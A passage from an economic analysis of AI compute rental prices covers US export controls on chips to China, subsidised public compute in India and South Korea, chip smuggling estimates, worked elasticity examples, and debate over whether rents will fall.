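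The objection about vague wording seems right. If a typical wait grows from three months to nine, a regulator could treat nine months as standard and find no backlog, or treat three as standard and find a backlog everywhere. The objection about prices applies mainly in a normal market. When sellers have sold out, a chip that can't go to a Chinese buyer will sell to an American one at a similar price. Later evidence has made the argument about power mostly outdated, at least for large buyers, who were short of memory and wafers in 2026.

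Even so, the bill would have had little effect on American prices by late 2026, because so few chips were going to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from the region in the quarter to October, about 2% of its revenue. If all of those chips had gone to other customers, supply to them would have risen by about 2%. Prices would then have been about 4% lower at a demand elasticity of 0.5, or 2% lower at an elasticity of 1. Rents would have fallen even less, because one quarter's sales are a small share of the chips in service.

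Congress removed the provision from the annual defence law in late 2025, after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. A milder version survived in an export rule of January 2026. Companies that want to sell H200-class chips to China must certify that the United States has a "sufficient" supply and that the exports will not divert factory capacity from American users.

The successor bill in Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, drops the right of first refusal and would instead block sales of Blackwell-class chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months. A House committee approved an earlier version 42 to 2 in January 2026. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the next defence law, which had not yet passed. That month Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, reminded Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the company had campaigned against it, after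 Huang told senators that the best chips should go to American companies.

### Public compute in India and South Korea

India runs one of the largest schemes that subsidise compute for outside users. The government approved a budget of about 10,400 crore rupees (roughly $1.2 billion) for its IndiaAI Mission in 2024. By late 2025 it had arranged access to about 38,000 GPUs owned by private providers at around 65 rupees (about 75 cents) an hour each, and it pays up to 40% of the bill. That price was less than half the hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract at the time, although the pool includes less powerful chips.

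A subsidy of this kind raises demand but doesn't increase the supply of chips. Suppose the subsidised users make up 10% of a market with fixed supply, the state pays 40% of their bill, and the elasticity of demand is 0.5. At the original rent, they would want 29% more compute, which would raise total demand by 2.9%. The rent would then rise by about 6% for everyone. The subsidised users would pay about 36% less per unit of compute than before instead of 40% less, so some of the subsidy would go to the chips' owners.

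India's scheme can't have changed world rental prices, because its 38,000 GPUs are about 0.2% of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by the end of 2025. It could affect prices inside India if providers there cannot import more chips.

South Korea's plan is larger and relies more on state purchase. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that the country would receive more than 260,000 of its GPUs. The government's programme would take up to 50,000 of them, beginning with about 13,000 in data centres run by Korean cloud companies. The government's share is about 19%, close to the 20 units in the worked example. But prices would rise by 56% only if Korea could get no chips beyond the 260,000 and the state's users were all new. Korean companies can also rent compute abroad, so the relevant total is closer to the world's supply than to Korea's.

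### How China directs chip supply

China steers demand instead of allocating a fixed stock of chips. In 2025 its regulators discouraged large technology companies from buying the Nvidia chips that US export rules still allowed. Reuters reported in November 2025 that data centres built with state money had to use Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. Some provinces cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips.

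These rules probably raise the price of compute inside China, because they push buyers towards the small supply of Chinese chips. They probably lower it elsewhere, because the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies do not buy are available to others. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling its licensed H200s to China, so the rules could free up few additional chips for buyers elsewhere.

Cheap electricity doesn't remove the scarcity either, because a data centre that cannot get enough chips gains little from a lower bill.

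### Rationing at controlled prices in wartime

The Second World War is the fullest American example of the state allocating scarce materials at fixed prices. The government first relied on priority ratings, much like those in use now. But military agencies gave top ratings to more orders than factories could fill, so a top rating soon no longer guaranteed delivery.

The War Production Board replaced most of that system in 1943 with the Controlled Materials Plan, which covered steel, copper and aluminium. Every three months, each agency stated how much of each metal its programmes needed. The board cut the total to what the mills could produce and gave each agency an allotment to divide among its contractors. Contractors could not order the metal without a share.

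Price ceilings held steel prices nearly level for most of the war. Car makers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942, but steel prices did not reflect that loss to civilians. When the government removed most price controls in 1946, consumer prices rose 18% in a year. Wartime savings account for some of that increase, so it is only a rough measure of how much the ceilings had held prices down.

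Congress gave President Truman similar tools for the Korean War, and the government again rationed copper and aluminium. The Defense Production Act still included price ceilings then. A modern allocation of AI chips would begin without them, so buyers outside it would face higher prices rather than shortages and queues, which would make the effect easier to measure.

The experience with priority ratings also applies to compute. A rating works because few orders have one. If the government and its contractors rated a large share of chip orders, the ratings would no longer determine whose orders were filled first, and officials would have to set quantities instead.

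### Seizure and what it does to investment

In 1952 President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike, but the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. A 1948 law does let a president take over a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces. The Constitution requires fair compensation for any property the government takes, so seizing chips would not make them cheap for the state.

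The immediate effect on everyone else depends on what the state does with the chips. If it takes over a data centre and keeps serving the same tenants, rents need not change, but if it evicts them to run new work of its own, the worked example applies.

Seizure can also reduce supply when production crosses borders. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips used in cars. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips, and carmakers ran short. The Dutch government suspended its intervention in November. AI chip designers also depend on factories in Taiwan and South Korea, so a government that seized a designer would not control production of its chips.

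The longer-term effect comes from what owners expect. In the earlier example, a $20 billion memory plant would bring in $30 billion if the shortage lasted and $8 billion in a glut, so it was worth building if the chance of a lasting shortage was above about 55%. Suppose the owner expects the state to take part of the output at a controlled price during a shortage, which cuts the $30 billion to $24 billion. The required chance rises to 75%, because (20 − 8)/(24 − 8) = 0.75, and this makes the next shortage more likely. The state could also get a claim on scarce chips by promising to buy output in a glut. That would lower the required chance, as customers' advance commitments do, and make the next shortage less likely.

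## Judging the effect of limits on what large buyers may purchase

A government can also change who gets chips by capping what a country or company may buy or by attaching conditions to large orders. These limits make compute more expensive for the buyers they restrict. At first, they should lower prices for everyone else, because the chips that one customer can't buy go to others. The effect after a few years depends on how suppliers and the restricted buyers respond.

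### What the limits apply to

Most limits on AI chips so far are export rules written by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). None of them restricts how many chips an American company may install in the United States.

BIS counts chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 at 16 bits has a TPP of about 16,000 (990 × 16).

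| Limit by | Main example | Size | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | AI Diffusion Rule | 790 million TPP per country, about 49,000 H100s | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| Company | AI Diffusion Rule | At most 7% of a company's chips in any one country outside the US and its allies | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| Size of order | Draft US export rule | Stricter conditions above 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips | Withdrawn in March 2026 |
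| Size of data centre | Remote access rule | 12 million TPP for Chinese and some other customers, about 750 H100s | In force since 19 November 2026 |

### US controls on China

In October 2022 BIS began to require licences for sales of advanced chips to China, and it normally refused to grant them. It tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits.

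In January 2026 BIS relaxed the rules for chips up to about the level of the H200. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider each application separately. The seller must show, among other things, that its total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States.

*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates how many H200s China could buy under the cap. If customers worldwide had bought 2.1 million H200s by the end of 2025 and installed 75% of them in the United States, China could buy about 790,000. The paper puts the upper limit at about one million, allowing for errors in the sales data and for AMD's comparable chip. The cap will hardly grow, because American buyers have moved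 on to newer chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the most elaborate system of caps, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, days before it left office. The rule placed few restrictions on the United States and 18 close allies, kept the near-ban on China, and set limits for most other countries. According to *The Parting Blow*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, each of these countries could import up to 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, after which BIS would normally refuse licences. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that a country could double its limit by signing an agreement with the United States, and that purchases of up to 1,700 H100s did not count towards the limit.

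Companies could buy more chips by meeting security requirements. A company based in one of the capped countries could buy the equivalent of 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). American and allied companies could qualify to build data centres almost anywhere. They had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

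The percentage limits would have grown with each company, but the country limits were fixed. With chip sales growing about 2.5-fold a year, a fixed limit soon becomes much tighter. Customers in a country that had reached its limit would have had to rent from the few companies still allowed to build there.

The AI Diffusion Rule had no direct effect on prices, because nobody enforced it. Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told officials to ignore it (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The formal repeal did not come until November 2026.

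### The draft rule on large orders

In early 2026 the Trump administration considered a rule with conditions that grew stricter as orders grew larger. It would have applied to allies too. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* describes the draft:

- Installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could avoid a licence if the exporter monitored them and the buyer used software that stopped the chips from joining a larger cluster.
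- Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their own government.
- Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also require visits from US officials.
- For 200,000 chips or more, the foreign country might have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft export rule in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The article argues that requiring buyers to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar they spent at home would have doubled their costs. That estimate seems too high, because the buyer would own a share of an American data centre and earn income from it. If a $10 billion investment earned three percentage points a year less than the buyer's best alternative, the requirement would cost the buyer $1.5 billion over five years,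 or 15% of the price of a $10 billion cluster.

Buyers can also avoid a sudden threshold by ordering just below it. A buyer who wants 210,000 chips has a good reason to order 199,000, so such a rule might change the size of orders more than the total demand for chips.

### The November 2026 rule on rented compute

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them abroad. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service was outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve these customers.

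The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s, which is about 330 B200s. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS counts linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between them. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems.

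The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

### Safety caps and data-centre moratoria

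Some AI safety groups want caps on compute to slow the development of dangerous systems. In late 2025 the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement that would require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents and ban the largest training runs. No government has adopted it.

A cap's effect on prices would depend on what it covered. A limit on training runs alone would lower chip rental prices by freeing chips to run existing models, while a limit on chip production would raise rental prices.

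A moratorium on new data centres would also raise chip rents, because chips are useless without a building and power. If it kept 10% of the world's chips switched off and the elasticity of demand were 0.5, rents would rise by about 23%, while the purchase price of chips would probably fall. Local moratoriums have a weaker effect because construction moves elsewhere. When Singapore stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, many developers built in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor instead. Some American counties paused approvals in 2025, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium that December, but the United States does not have one.

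### What a cap does to the price at first

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, which rent for $2.40 per GPU-hour. Large buyers use 60 units and everyone else uses 40. A government then caps the large buyers at 45, which leaves 55 for the others. If the others' elasticity of demand is 0.5, they will rent all 55 only if the price falls 47%, to $1.27, since (40/55)^(1/0.5) = 0.53. With an elasticity of 1 the price would fall 27%, and with an elasticity of 2 it would fall 15%.

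A cap of 65 would have no effect, because the large buyers were not going to use that much.

The example also assumes that sellers were not rationing chips at $2.40. If the smaller buyers already wanted 55 units at that price but could get only 40, the cap would let them buy all 55 and leave the price unchanged.

Nvidia expects something similar from the November rule. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. That is about 6% to 8% of the $740 billion in total revenue that Nvidia's forecasts imply for fiscal 2028. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that the rule would not affect revenue because Nvidia has such a long backlog of orders. If she is right, other customers will get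 their chips sooner and pay about the same. Kress had an interest in reassuring investors, but the long waits for Nvidia's chips during 2026 support her answer.

### Suppliers may build less

At $1.27 an hour, nobody would buy new servers, which need to earn about $2.40. Supply would then grow more slowly until the price recovered. At $2.40, the large buyers would use their 45 units and the others would want 40, so the price would return to its old level once supply was down to 85 units, 15% lower than without the cap. Supply could still grow 2.0-fold in a year, instead of 2.35-fold.

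This would probably take more than a year, because most of the coming year's chips are already in production. It could also push the price above $2.40 if suppliers cut their plans by more than 15%.

CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argues more broadly that export limits slow innovation over time by costing American chipmakers foreign revenue and partners. Nvidia's orders show little sign of this. Its commitments to buy parts and factory capacity more than tripled between April and October 2026, while its access to China remained limited. When Nvidia paused H200 production for China in March 2026, it moved the factory capacity to Rubin chips.

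Nobody has tried capping purchases by American hyperscalers. Such a cap would be a more serious test, because these companies provide more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

### Restricted buyers may pay intermediaries

In the worked example, if the capped buyers' elasticity is also 0.5, they would want exactly 45 units at a price of 2.40 × (60/45)^(1/0.5) = $4.27. They would pay up to $4.27 for an extra GPU-hour that anyone else can rent for $1.27. An intermediary could therefore earn at most $3.00 per GPU-hour by renting chips and re-renting them to the capped buyers.

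If intermediaries supplied 10 of the 15 units that the large buyers had lost, the open-market price would be $1.90, only 21% below its old level. If they supplied all 15, the price would return to $2.40, and the large buyers would also pay the intermediaries' fees. Avoiding the limit in this way would therefore undo most of the benefit to other customers.

The growth of data centres for Chinese customers in Southeast Asia shows that Chinese companies rent chips abroad on a large scale. The contracts are private, so it is hard to tell how much extra the customers paid. The November rule makes such rentals much harder. A Chinese company that wanted to rent 100,000 H100s without a licence would need more than 130 unconnected data centres, each with no other Chinese customers.

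### Smuggled chips carry a premium

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI combined two estimates of chip smuggling into China. For the first, it started from indictments and press investigations alleging that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. It assumed that these cases represent about a quarter of all smuggling, allowed for false or exaggerated allegations, and got a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each handled and got 700,000.

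The two results are reasonably close, but both depend heavily on guesses. The detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged chips, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Courts have not tested most of the allegations.

Trade records provide some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

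Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million, or roughly $51,500 each. In another, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a markup of only 28%.

Only the buyers of smuggled chips pay this premium, but smuggling also leaves fewer chips for everyone else. If the 3% of the world's compute that was smuggled into China had stayed outside, rents outside China would have been about 6% lower, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. The difference would be smaller if the Chinese buyers had rented chips abroad instead of smuggling them.

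### Different prices in different regions

Export limits can split the market, but the price gap depends on the chip and on whether the sale is legal. Nvidia reportedly offered the H200 to Chinese customers at about $27,000 in early 2026, below the $30,000 to $34,000 that IFP found in American online markets. After discounts, some large American buyers may have paid less than Chinese customers.

Computation cost much more on the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China. Epoch AI reports that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. That is about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, roughly three times the price of an H100. The gap is smaller for running models, because the H20 has faster memory than the H100.

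A split market can also leave chips idle. Around 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in November 2026 because China had not let them in, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That is more than a quarter of the 2.1 million H200s that IFP estimates customers had bought by the end of 2025. H200 rents outside China more than doubled between January and October, so customers there would probably have used those chips.

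### Whether sales to China take chips from American buyers

The GAIN AI Act was based on the assumption that sales to China leave fewer chips for American buyers. IFP found that this was probably true of newly made chips in early 2026, but less clearly so of chips already in stock.

Nvidia had up to 950,000 H200s in stock by March 2026. Its sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, because customers preferred to wait for Blackwells. IFP therefore found only weak evidence that exporting the stock would deprive American buyers of chips.

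A newly made H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a B200 needs eight of the same kind. If memory makers can't produce more, making 100,000 new H200s for China means making 75,000 fewer B200s, which together would have done 1.7 times as much computation as the H200s. IFP presents this loss as an upper limit because the supply of memory is not completely fixed.

By contrast, CSIS quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, as saying in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. The 2026 shortage showed that this was too optimistic.

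Higher rents have also weakened IFP's conclusion about existing stock. At the $6.53 an hour that Ornn reported for the H200 in late 2026, a chip rented out 70% of the time would earn about $40,000 a year, before server, power and space costs. Many American cloud companies would probably have bought H200s at $27,000.

Even so, the effect on prices is small. Nvidia made about 250,000 H200s for China in early 2026. At IFP's upper limit, they displaced about 188,000 B200s, or 430,000 H100-equivalents. That is 1.5% of estimated 2026 sales and less than 1% of all chips sold by the end of that year, so the displacement would have raised rents by no more than about 2%.

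### How to tell whether a limit binds

A limit binds if buyers would purchase more without it, so judging one takes evidence of demand as well as the text of the rule. By January 2026 Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, about twice what the US cap allowed, which suggests that the cap would bind. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), US licences reportedly allowed some companies up to 100,000 chips each, most of them for use outside mainland China.

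But actual sales were much lower. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of China sales in the quarter to October would equal about 90,000 H200s at $27,000 each, roughly a tenth of the cap. Several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. China's import approvals were therefore the tighter limit, and a higher US cap would have changed little.

Several facts together would be good evidence that a limit binds:

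- Many orders stop just below a threshold, such as 199,000 chips under a rule that changes at 200,000.
- Restricted buyers pay more than others for the same chip, after tariffs and shipping.
- Imports rise quickly in nearby countries that have few AI companies of their own.
- Purchases jump soon after the government relaxes the limit.

If the November rule forces Chinese companies to give up large amounts of rented compute after mid-February 2027, the chips they were renting should come onto the market in Southeast Asia, and rents there should fall relative to rents in the United States. If neither happens, the companies have probably obtained licences, found other ways to keep their access, or rented less than regulators thought.

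## Making a price forecast and testing it against the case for a fall

Each of the four mechanisms keeps the price of compute up, either by raising the cost of supplying a GPU-hour or by leaving buyers with fewer GPU-hours than they want at that cost. A forecaster can therefore estimate the supply cost and the market-clearing price for each future date and take the higher one. Rental prices can't stay below the supply cost for long, because companies would stop buying new servers, and they can stay above it only while supply can't expand.

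### Estimating the two numbers

The cost floor is the cost of producing the hardware, plus a normal margin for each company that sells it, plus the cost of running it. The right margin for Nvidia depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. For a year or two, it is the margin in Nvidia's actual prices, because buyers have to pay those prices. A lower margin is defensible for 2030, because competition may have reduced Nvidia's markup by then.

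Using a server's price as if it were a chip's can put the floor far too high. TrendForce cites an estimate that an A100, priced at $199,000 in 2020, had to rent for about $4 an hour for five years to break even, while it actually rented for $2.40 at first and $1.65 later. But $199,000 was the price of a server with eight A100s. Over five years, that is $4.54 an hour for the server, or 57 cents per chip, before running costs. Rents were well above the break-even level.

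The market-clearing price comes from the earlier formula, P = (D/S)^(1/e). State allocation for new work lowers S for everyone else, and a cap on some buyers' purchases lowers D for the rest. A vendor's markup raises the price floor, or lowers S if the vendor holds back output.

### A three-year example

Suppose the rent index for an H100-equivalent hour is 100 today and the rent equals the cost floor. Suppose also that the floor falls 24% a year and the elasticity of demand is 1.

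| Case | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost floor, with no shortage | 76 | 58 | 44 |
| Shortage every year (D = 4, S = 3) | 133 | 178 | 237 |
| Supply grows as fast as demand from year two (D = S) | 133 | 133 | 133 |
| Supply outgrows demand from year two (D = 2, S = 3) | 133 | 89 | 59 |

After three years, the forecast with a lasting shortage is more than five times the forecast without one.

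If supply grows only as fast as demand, rents stop rising but don't fall, because the gap that opened in the first year remains. Rents fall only when supply grows faster than demand. Even in the last case, the index ends a third above the floor. A customer who signed a three-year contract at 133 would pay 42% more in total than one who rented year by year.

If demand kept growing fourfold, supply would have to grow about ninefold in year two to bring the index from 133 back to the floor of 58, which is implausible. A quick return to the old trend therefore requires weaker demand, for example because new models need much less compute per task.

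A lower elasticity makes both the rise and the fall steeper. If e is 0.5, the last case gives 178, then 79, then 35. The floor in year three is 44, so the method gives 44 for that year instead of 35. Rents could still stay at 35 for a while, because owners of existing chips need only cover their running costs.

The formula can also be used to work out how slowly demand would have to grow for rents to fall. The earlier estimates of chip sales imply that the computing power in service will grow about 2.3-fold in 2027. For rents to fall 24% that year, demand at a constant rent could grow only 1.7-fold if e is 1, or twofold if e is 0.5. In the year to April 2026, it grew an estimated 3.2-fold if e is 1, or 2.9-fold if e is 0.5. Supply may arrive slightly faster than planned, because cloud executives expect Rubin racks to be much easier to install than Blackwell ones, according to Liu's *Nvidia’s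 New Rubin Servers Offer Early Relief to Cloud Providers*.

### Signs that separate the mechanisms

The four mechanisms can produce the same rise in rents, but they affect other things differently.

| Sign | Demand outruns supply | Vendor raises its markup | State allocation | Purchase limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order queues | Long for almost everyone | Short | Long outside the state's scheme | Long for restricted buyers, shorter for others |
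| Vendor's gross margin | Steady or rising | Rising | Little change | Steady or falling |
| Component prices | Rising quickly | Flat or falling | Rising if the state places new orders | Flat or falling |
| Gaps between buyers or countries | Small for the same chip and terms | Small, unless the vendor favours some customers | Large between users inside and outside the scheme | Large between restricted and other buyers |
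| Chips standing idle | Very few | Few, but factories have spare capacity | Some in state clusters | Many where the rules strand them |

In a glut, queues disappear, component prices fall and chips stand idle in every region.

For most of 2026 the signs outside China matched the first column. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes start-ups signing with unreliable providers, some without proper security, because established ones wanted multiyear contracts and larger down payments. By October, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract was 60% higher than a year earlier. Nvidia's margin held near 75% while memory prices rose, which also fits a shortage better than a growing markup.

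In July, Meta and SpaceX were renting out spare servers while Amazon raised the price of some reserved GPU capacity by 20%. Arpu explains this apparent contradiction by the differences between kinds of compute. A cluster with the wrong location, network or contract length doesn't help a customer, so a few idle machines are weak evidence of a glut.

China is a clear example of how purchase limits affect prices. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post, puts the price of an eight-chip B300 server at about $3 million in China and $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States. The Chinese price rose from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million in April 2026 and 22 million in November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports a wider gap, $2.8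 million against about $600,000. Meanwhile, US rents for the B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. Data centres in Southeast Asia had begun to sell machines that they could no longer easily rent to Chinese customers.

Late November also brought signs of a wider fall. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, citing The Information, reports that

- an executive at a company that runs AI models for customers saw multiyear rents for some of Nvidia's best server chips fall 30% to 40% within weeks
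- Eugene Cheah, chief executive of Featherless AI, signed three- to five-year Blackwell leases at up to 20% below October's average
- Ornn's B200 price fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November
- 59% of the people at a GPU contract trading event were sellers and 23% were buyers.

The largest figure comes from one unnamed person at a resale event, which attracts people with something to sell. Cheah's contracts and Ornn's index are better evidence, and they show a smaller fall.

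UDN's *周末鬼故事多一則？* reports that some AI developers were also reselling compute they regretted renting. The article cites a TechCrunch report that the main rent indexes had stayed fairly stable, which suggests that some companies had booked too much compute while others still had too little. But those indexes mostly cover neoclouds, so they could miss a change at the hyperscalers.

### Why H100 rents fell after the first shortage

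The case for a fall starts with the H100, whose supply grew quickly in 2024, when TSMC's packaging capacity rose about 2.6-fold. Customers also began to release chips they had hoarded. TweakTown's *NVIDIA AI GPU customers 'offloading' chips, selling hard-to-buy excess AI GPU hardware* describes companies reselling GPUs as waiting times shortened, because unused machines were expensive to keep. Amazon had also let customers book H100s for short periods, so they had less reason to own spare ones.

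Demand changed too. In October 2024, KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply but experts say no cause for panic* attributed the fall in rents to oversupply and a lack of immediate uses. Customers who had signed annual contracts for many servers had become more careful about cost. According to SemiAnalysis, cloud companies with spare machines then competed on price to keep them in use before the next generation of chips arrived.

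The size of the fall depends on the contract. Between late 2023 and October 2025, one-year rental prices fell about 24% a year, the same as the long-run trend in the price of computation, while the composite index fell about 35% a year. This suggests that customers on one-year contracts mostly saw the normal effect of better chips, while the sharper fall elsewhere came from the loss of scarcity rent. The match with the trend may be partly coincidence, since one-year prices in 2023 probably included some scarcity rent too.

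The first shortage eased within about two years because packaging, its tightest limit, is relatively quick to expand. Memory and wafer production, the limits in 2026, take longer to expand because they need new plants. The H100's history is therefore good evidence that chip shortages end, but weak evidence that this one will end as quickly.

### How memory booms end

Memory shortages have often turned into gluts. High prices lead makers to expand, and customers who fear worse shortages order more than they need. By the time the new plants open, customers are working through their stocks. The boom of 2017 and 2018 ended this way, and the contract price of a common 8-gigabit memory chip fell by about two-thirds between September 2018 and the end of 2019. After the pandemic boom in PCs and phones, SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion) in 2023.

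Analysts at the South Korean firm BNK Investment & Securities expect prices for PC memory and storage to drop sharply again by mid-2027, according to KP.RU's *Конец эпохи дорогих комплектующих*. They think AI companies' memory buying has peaked and left too much stock in the supply chain, and they forecast an 89% fall in SK Hynix's operating profit by 2028. Their price forecast conflicts with TrendForce's forecast of small further rises through 2027 and with Samsung's expectation of a shortage through 2028. BNK's forecast depends on how much of the 2026 demand was hoarding, which nobody outside the companies can measure well.

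Even if BNK is right about ordinary memory, compute might not become much cheaper straight away, because HBM contracts and Nvidia's advance orders would delay the effect. Memory is a small part of what customers pay for a chip. If the memory in a B200 cost half of Epoch AI's estimate, the chip would cost about $1,800 less to make, or 5% of a $35,000 price. The larger effect would come from increased HBM output, because memory makers would have a reason to produce more HBM once they no longer earned high prices on ordinary memory.

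### The argument that old chips lose their value

In December 2025 Mihir Kshirsagar, of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, set out reasons to expect a fall in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. Nvidia had argued that old chips keep their value because they move down a chain of buyers, from training new models to running existing ones and then to general scientific computing. Kshirsagar replied that this requires three conditions:

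- Enough buyers want old chips. Nvidia's data-centre revenue exceeded $115 billion a year, and the buyers further down the chain were a fraction of that size.
- New chips do not arrive faster than the old ones find buyers. Nvidia releases a better generation every 12 to 18 months, and Kshirsagar compared this to Tesla's price cuts, after which used Teslas lost 25% to 30% of their value in a year.
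- Rents for old chips are high enough to repay their owners. H100 rents had fallen about 70% from their peak, and on 17 December Silicon Data put the H100 at $2.10 an hour and the A100 at $1.35.

The case for a fall in prices is strongest for data centres with a fixed power supply. If a new chip does five times as much work per watt, an owner earns only a fifth as much from each kilowatt used on old chips. The owner should then replace the old chips even if they still work, and their resale value could approach zero.

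Kshirsagar's reading of the rents is less convincing. He argued that H100s were renting for little more than their running costs. But on the earlier cost figures, running an H100 costs about 80 cents per busy hour including electricity, so more than half of the $2.10 rent was left to go towards the purchase price. He also took the small gap between H100 and A100 rents as a sign that prices had collapsed. But the A100 does about a third of the H100's 16-bit arithmetic, so customers renting it at $1.35 were paying about twice as much per operation. The small gap is as consistent with strong demand for old chips as with a collapse.

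His second condition didn't bring rents down in the following months because customers couldn't get enough Blackwells. The power argument failed for the same reason, but it would apply again if chips became plentiful while power stayed scarce.

In Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*, the investor Michael Burry argues that old chips earned more in 2026 because memory and power were short, not because the chips last. Rents should therefore drop when those shortages ease and Rubin arrives in volume. He also objects that Nvidia based its chart of high residual values on a model of eight years of future rental income, not on resale prices.

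Burry draws a parallel with the computer-leasing business of the late 1960s. Leasing companies undercut IBM by spreading the cost of its mainframes over eight years, while IBM used four. The machines kept working, but rents collapsed when IBM launched its System/370, and leasing shares had fallen about 80% by 1970. Burry held options that gain value if Nvidia's shares fall, so he had a financial interest in the comparison. It still points to a real weakness in the 2026 evidence, because high rents during a shortage are a poor guide to what a six-year-old chip will earn once the shortage ends.

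### What the Simon–Ehrlich wager teaches

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that $1,000 worth of five metals would cost more, after inflation, in 1990. Ehrlich expected a growing population to make them scarce. Instead, their real price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576. High prices had encouraged new mines, and users had found substitutes, such as aluminium for tin in cans.

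Dwarkesh cites the Simon–Ehrlich wager as an objection to his own forecast that compute will be very expensive, because the forecast resembles past mistakes about scarcity. He replies that chip supply responds to price much more slowly than metal supply does, and that compute has fewer substitutes. He adds that Ehrlich would have won the bet in some other decades.

The reply holds up for the next two years or so, because most chips for 2027 are already in production and new memory plants will barely have opened. It is weaker over ten years, the length of the wager. AI chip output has grown about 2.5-fold a year, far faster than any metal's. Better algorithms can also substitute for compute, and Gundlach and colleagues credit them with a threefold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given test score. Dwarkesh accepts that compute will eventually be cheap again, so the two sides mainly disagree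 about when that will happen.

### How debt could bring rents down

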